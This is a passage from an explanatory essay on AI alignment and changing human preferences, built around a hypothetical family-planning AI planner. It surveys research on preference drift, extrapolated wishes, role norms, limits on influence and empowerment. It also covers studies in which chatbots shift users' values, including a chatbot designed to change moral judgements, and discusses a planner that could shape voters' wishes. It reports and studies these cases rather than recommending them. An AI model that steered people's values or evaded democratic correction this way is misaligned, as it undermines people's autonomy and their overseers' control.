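Tomašev and colleagues also warn that very fast updating could make a system swing back and forth. And the system may have influenced the new data it uses to update. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that developers can keep machine-written text out of their training data, but cannot recover how people would have behaved if AI had never influenced them. Similarly, a planner that surveys people who grew up under its policies cannot recover how they would have answered without those policies.

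### Telling a change of mind from noise

A system that updates often also has to detect when people have really changed their minds. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shows how hard this is. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. In each session they compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients, who differed in eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognize them.

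The researchers used each session's choices to model how the person was deciding. They then divided people at the median, by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how much their way of deciding changed:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Way of deciding | People |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent | More stable | 147 |
| More consistent | Less stable | 49 |
| Less consistent | More stable | 55 |
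| Less consistent | Less stable | 153 |

(Dividing at the median makes about half the people "unstable" by definition, so the table does not show how common instability is.)

People with consistent answers came to rely more on whichever detail mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired and taken a shortcut. An AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both produce the same choices. One type of personalized AI model made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people in the last row than for the 147 in the first. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices.

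In surveys of ideal family size, a change in the questionnaire or in who takes part can shift the average even when people's ideals stay the same. This may explain much of the jump in western German women's average ideal between 2001 and 2006. Random errors are a smaller problem in a large sample because they mostly cancel out, with about as many people saying three when they mean two as the reverse.

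Even a real change in the average answer would not be enough for a planner to decide what to do. The planner would learn more by interviewing the same women again and asking why their answers had changed. If they blamed the cost of larger flats, the planner would have a reason to build cheaper ones. It would then need to check whether the women's answers changed back, because people's explanations can be mistaken or self-serving.

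### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses more modest versions, in which a system serves the preferences one person would have if they were better informed or had thought for longer.

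This approach is most useful when a wish depends on a factual mistake. Villagers in Burkina Faso overestimated child deaths, but hearing the correct figure did not change their beliefs or how many children they had. A planner who concluded from their mistake that they would want fewer children if they were well informed would be serving a wish they did not have.

Better information also cannot always settle whether to serve a person's earlier or later values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. To extrapolate the wishes of a Catholic couple in France in 1760, a planner would have to decide whether the couple would still be Catholic if they knew more, and believers and unbelievers would answer that question differently.

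Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes agree guards against imposing one group's values on another. But Amish couples and their neighbours might still disagree about family size however much they learned, and the planner would then have no instruction to follow. The planner's conclusions would also be hard to check. For example, no survey could have disproved a claim in 1965 that couples who wanted five children would want two if they knew more.

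### Norms that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than treat preferences as its target. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. Because some choices are hard and neither option may be better, it helps people decide without trying to optimize their lives. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others.

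Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say developers already do something similar. When people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are applying a standard to the chatbot rather than reporting what they want in their own lives.

The new aim the 1994 Cairo conference set for family planning was a norm of this kind. A planner whose role was to help women have the number of children they want could not withhold contraception to keep families large or pressure pregnant women to have abortions. Norms can also allow schools while forbidding posters that shame large families, a distinction that was not possible with the planner's scores.

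But in 1965 many governments wanted to limit population growth, so they would have agreed on a different role for the planner. Later generations could not have taken part in that agreement, and by 1994 the norms had changed. Designers who replace preferences with norms still have to decide which generation's norms to use.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many AI systems with different norms to one that serves humanity's combined preferences, partly because a single system would concentrate power. This might suit a country with Amish or Haredi communities, which could then have their own schools and assistants. It would also give those communities a new way to keep their children from learning about other ways of life.

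Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have published rules that forbid their models to manipulate users. Such rules limit how a model may influence people, but a model that follows them can still move many people in the same direction. When Tomašev and colleagues added a single set of developer-chosen values to their simulation, groups became more alike, even those with little contact. For example, if a community's way of life drew its members towards having six children, and a shared assistant drew them equally strongly towards two, they would end up wanting four.

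### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and try to set limits on that influence. In their Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve people's well-being, but it may use only policies that meet certain constraints. They propose five, applied here to the planner:

| Constraint | What it requires | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | People's wants, goals, identity and values should not stay in conflict | Could help parents who want many children only for support in old age to reconsider once they have pensions |
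| Reflective endorsement | People should approve of the outcome afterwards | Rules out most unwanted births |
| Bounded influence | Preferences should not move too far from a baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | The system should not make factual mistakes worse | Could not exaggerate child deaths |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what people want, the more it should keep their options open | Keeps schools, contraception and family flats available |

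Reflective endorsement alone, like the final standard, would let the planner persuade people to want whatever it had given them. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this by limiting how much the planner can persuade people.

Suppose people in each of three generations would want 5 children without the planner, but 5, 3.5 and 2 with its schools. The differences are 0, 1.5 and 3, or 4.5 in total. If the designers allow a total of 3, the planner cannot build all the schools, but it could build enough that the second generation wants 4 children and the third wants 3. If schools would have spread anyway, building them uses none of the allowance, and keeping children out of school uses 4.5.

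Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula as written limits how far preferences are from the baseline at any moment. If the desired number of children can differ from the baseline by at most one, the planner could not help bring it down from five to two, even over several centuries, unless that would have happened without the planner.

They recognize that a baseline without intervention is a poor choice where existing customs cause harm, and they suggest comparing an AI teacher's influence with a human tutor's. Designers would have to choose a baseline for the planner too. If they chose a good education ministry, the planner could build schools freely, because the ministry would also have changed people's wishes. The proposal makes such choices explicit but does not specify how to make them or how large the limits should be.

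### Keeping options open

The fifth constraint could also protect later generations, whose wishes are always uncertain. Researchers often measure empowerment by how much a person's actions determine what happens to them. Couples who can reliably have any number of children from zero to seven have eight possible outcomes, or three bits of control (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A strictly enforced one-child limit leaves two outcomes, or one bit. Couples with no way to prevent births, who will have about six children whatever they intend, have almost no control.

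By this measure, a country with schools and contraception is better than one that keeps its people wanting five children by denying them an education. The standards that compared only desired and actual family size could not give that result. Empowerment also counts against both forced childbearing and China's birth limits, without requiring anyone to decide how many children people should want.

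The number of options people have does not show which options are worth having. A couple who want two children gain little from being able to have seven. A planner that maximized only the number of options might spend money on six-bedroom flats that hardly anyone wanted.

Options for different people can also conflict. Amish children would have more choices if they stayed in school longer, but if most of them then left the Amish community, later generations might have none to join. Small families limit later options too, because a generation with far fewer potential mothers could not quickly restore the old number of births even if it wanted to. Keeping that option open would require more births now, from women who may not want them.

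### Do chatbots hold values in place or move them?

How strict these limits need to be depends on how much AI systems influence people. Some researchers fear lock-in, in which AI systems keep repeating people's existing views back to them until alternatives disappear. Others worry that AI will change people's values faster than they notice.

Qiu and colleagues simulated lock-in with 100 imaginary people, all played by the same small language model. These people consulted an AI authority that had formed its views by reading theirs. Opinions on each of four topics, including whether population decline would be good for younger generations, ended up close to one extreme. Some people who had feared that a smaller workforce would hurt innovation came to believe that well-managed decline would be beneficial. But because one model played both the people and the authority, opinions may have been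 drifting towards the views that model tends to express.

Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence in about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with a chatbot over a year. Messages about morality, politics and religion became less varied among users of GPT-4 but more varied among users of GPT-3.5. What people wrote may differ from what they believed.

The best evidence that ordinary conversations change people's values comes from a randomized experiment. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

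People who had talked to a chatbot nevertheless gave more weight to personal interests and less to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to medium effect. The difference came mainly from "self-enhancement" values, such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. A chatbot told not to promote values may therefore still affect people's values, though perhaps only briefly.

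The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none.

Many people talk to chatbots every day, so single conversations may be a poor guide to how chatbots affect them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Researchers asked before and after whether people would turn to an AI or a human to discuss personal issues. Emotional support from AI shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen to receive it.

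Lock-in and faster drift could happen together. A popular chatbot might shift many people's values in the same direction, and later versions that learned from those people might keep their values there.

### AI and the number of children people want

No study seems to have measured whether AI has changed how many children people want. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, argues that it could. Social media feeds and search engines filter what people see about the best age to have children, the cost of raising them and fears of overpopulation. Women may see more of this material than men, including advertisements for egg freezing. Adserà says it is unclear whether such information helps or harms people's decisions, and calls for research on how it affects ideal family size.

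Most of the other effects she discusses would change people's circumstances. AI could raise or lower the wages of mothers and fathers, make fertility treatment more successful, or affect whom people meet through dating apps. In a survey she cites, 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39 percent of the time people spend on domestic work. The estimate was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for caring for others. If this happens, couples may have more children even if they don't want more than they did before.

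The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is weak evidence that chatbots will lower desired family size. European women who score higher on openness to change are more likely to be childless, but the shift in the experiment was mostly in self-enhancement and soon faded. The pope's visit to Brazil is another reason for caution, since it changed women's plans considerably but had no lasting effect on family size.

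Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly varying how chatbots respond to questions about children and asking users about their ideals and plans months later. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers, which would let researchers outside the AI companies run such experiments. Researchers would have to follow people for many years to learn about completed family size.

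### The case for present wishes under democratic control

Letting people alive today decide may be enough, as long as their successors can decide again. An elected parliament would set the planner's goals for a few years at a time and could change or replace the planner. Voters could consider schooling, women's freedom and the cost of pensions together, without combining them into a single score.

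The main argument for this approach is that every other proposal also depends on someone's judgement. Somebody has to choose the baseline, write the norms or decide what well-informed people would want. Elected representatives have a better claim than a company's engineers to make these choices, and voters can remove those representatives. China kept its one-child rule for about two decades after fertility fell below replacement, and the couples it affected could not vote the government out.

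Voting does not protect everyone a policy affects. Children and future generations have no vote, and a majority may care little what an Amish or Haredi minority wants. Democracies also paid for population control in poorer countries, whose people could not vote in the donors' elections. Supporters can fairly reply that any school or pension law raises these problems, and that it would be odd to hold an AI planner to a standard no education ministry has met.

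That reply is weaker if the planner also shapes what voters want. If the planner held back schools, people might keep voting for large families and few schools because they had known nothing else. An education ministry influences voters too, but it doesn't answer their private questions every day, as an AI assistant can.

Democratic control therefore works better if people have sources of information that the planner does not run, such as independent surveys, a free press and competing AI systems. It also helps if people can see other ways of life. If some districts built schools first, parents elsewhere could see how girls' lives and family sizes changed there before deciding whether they wanted the same.
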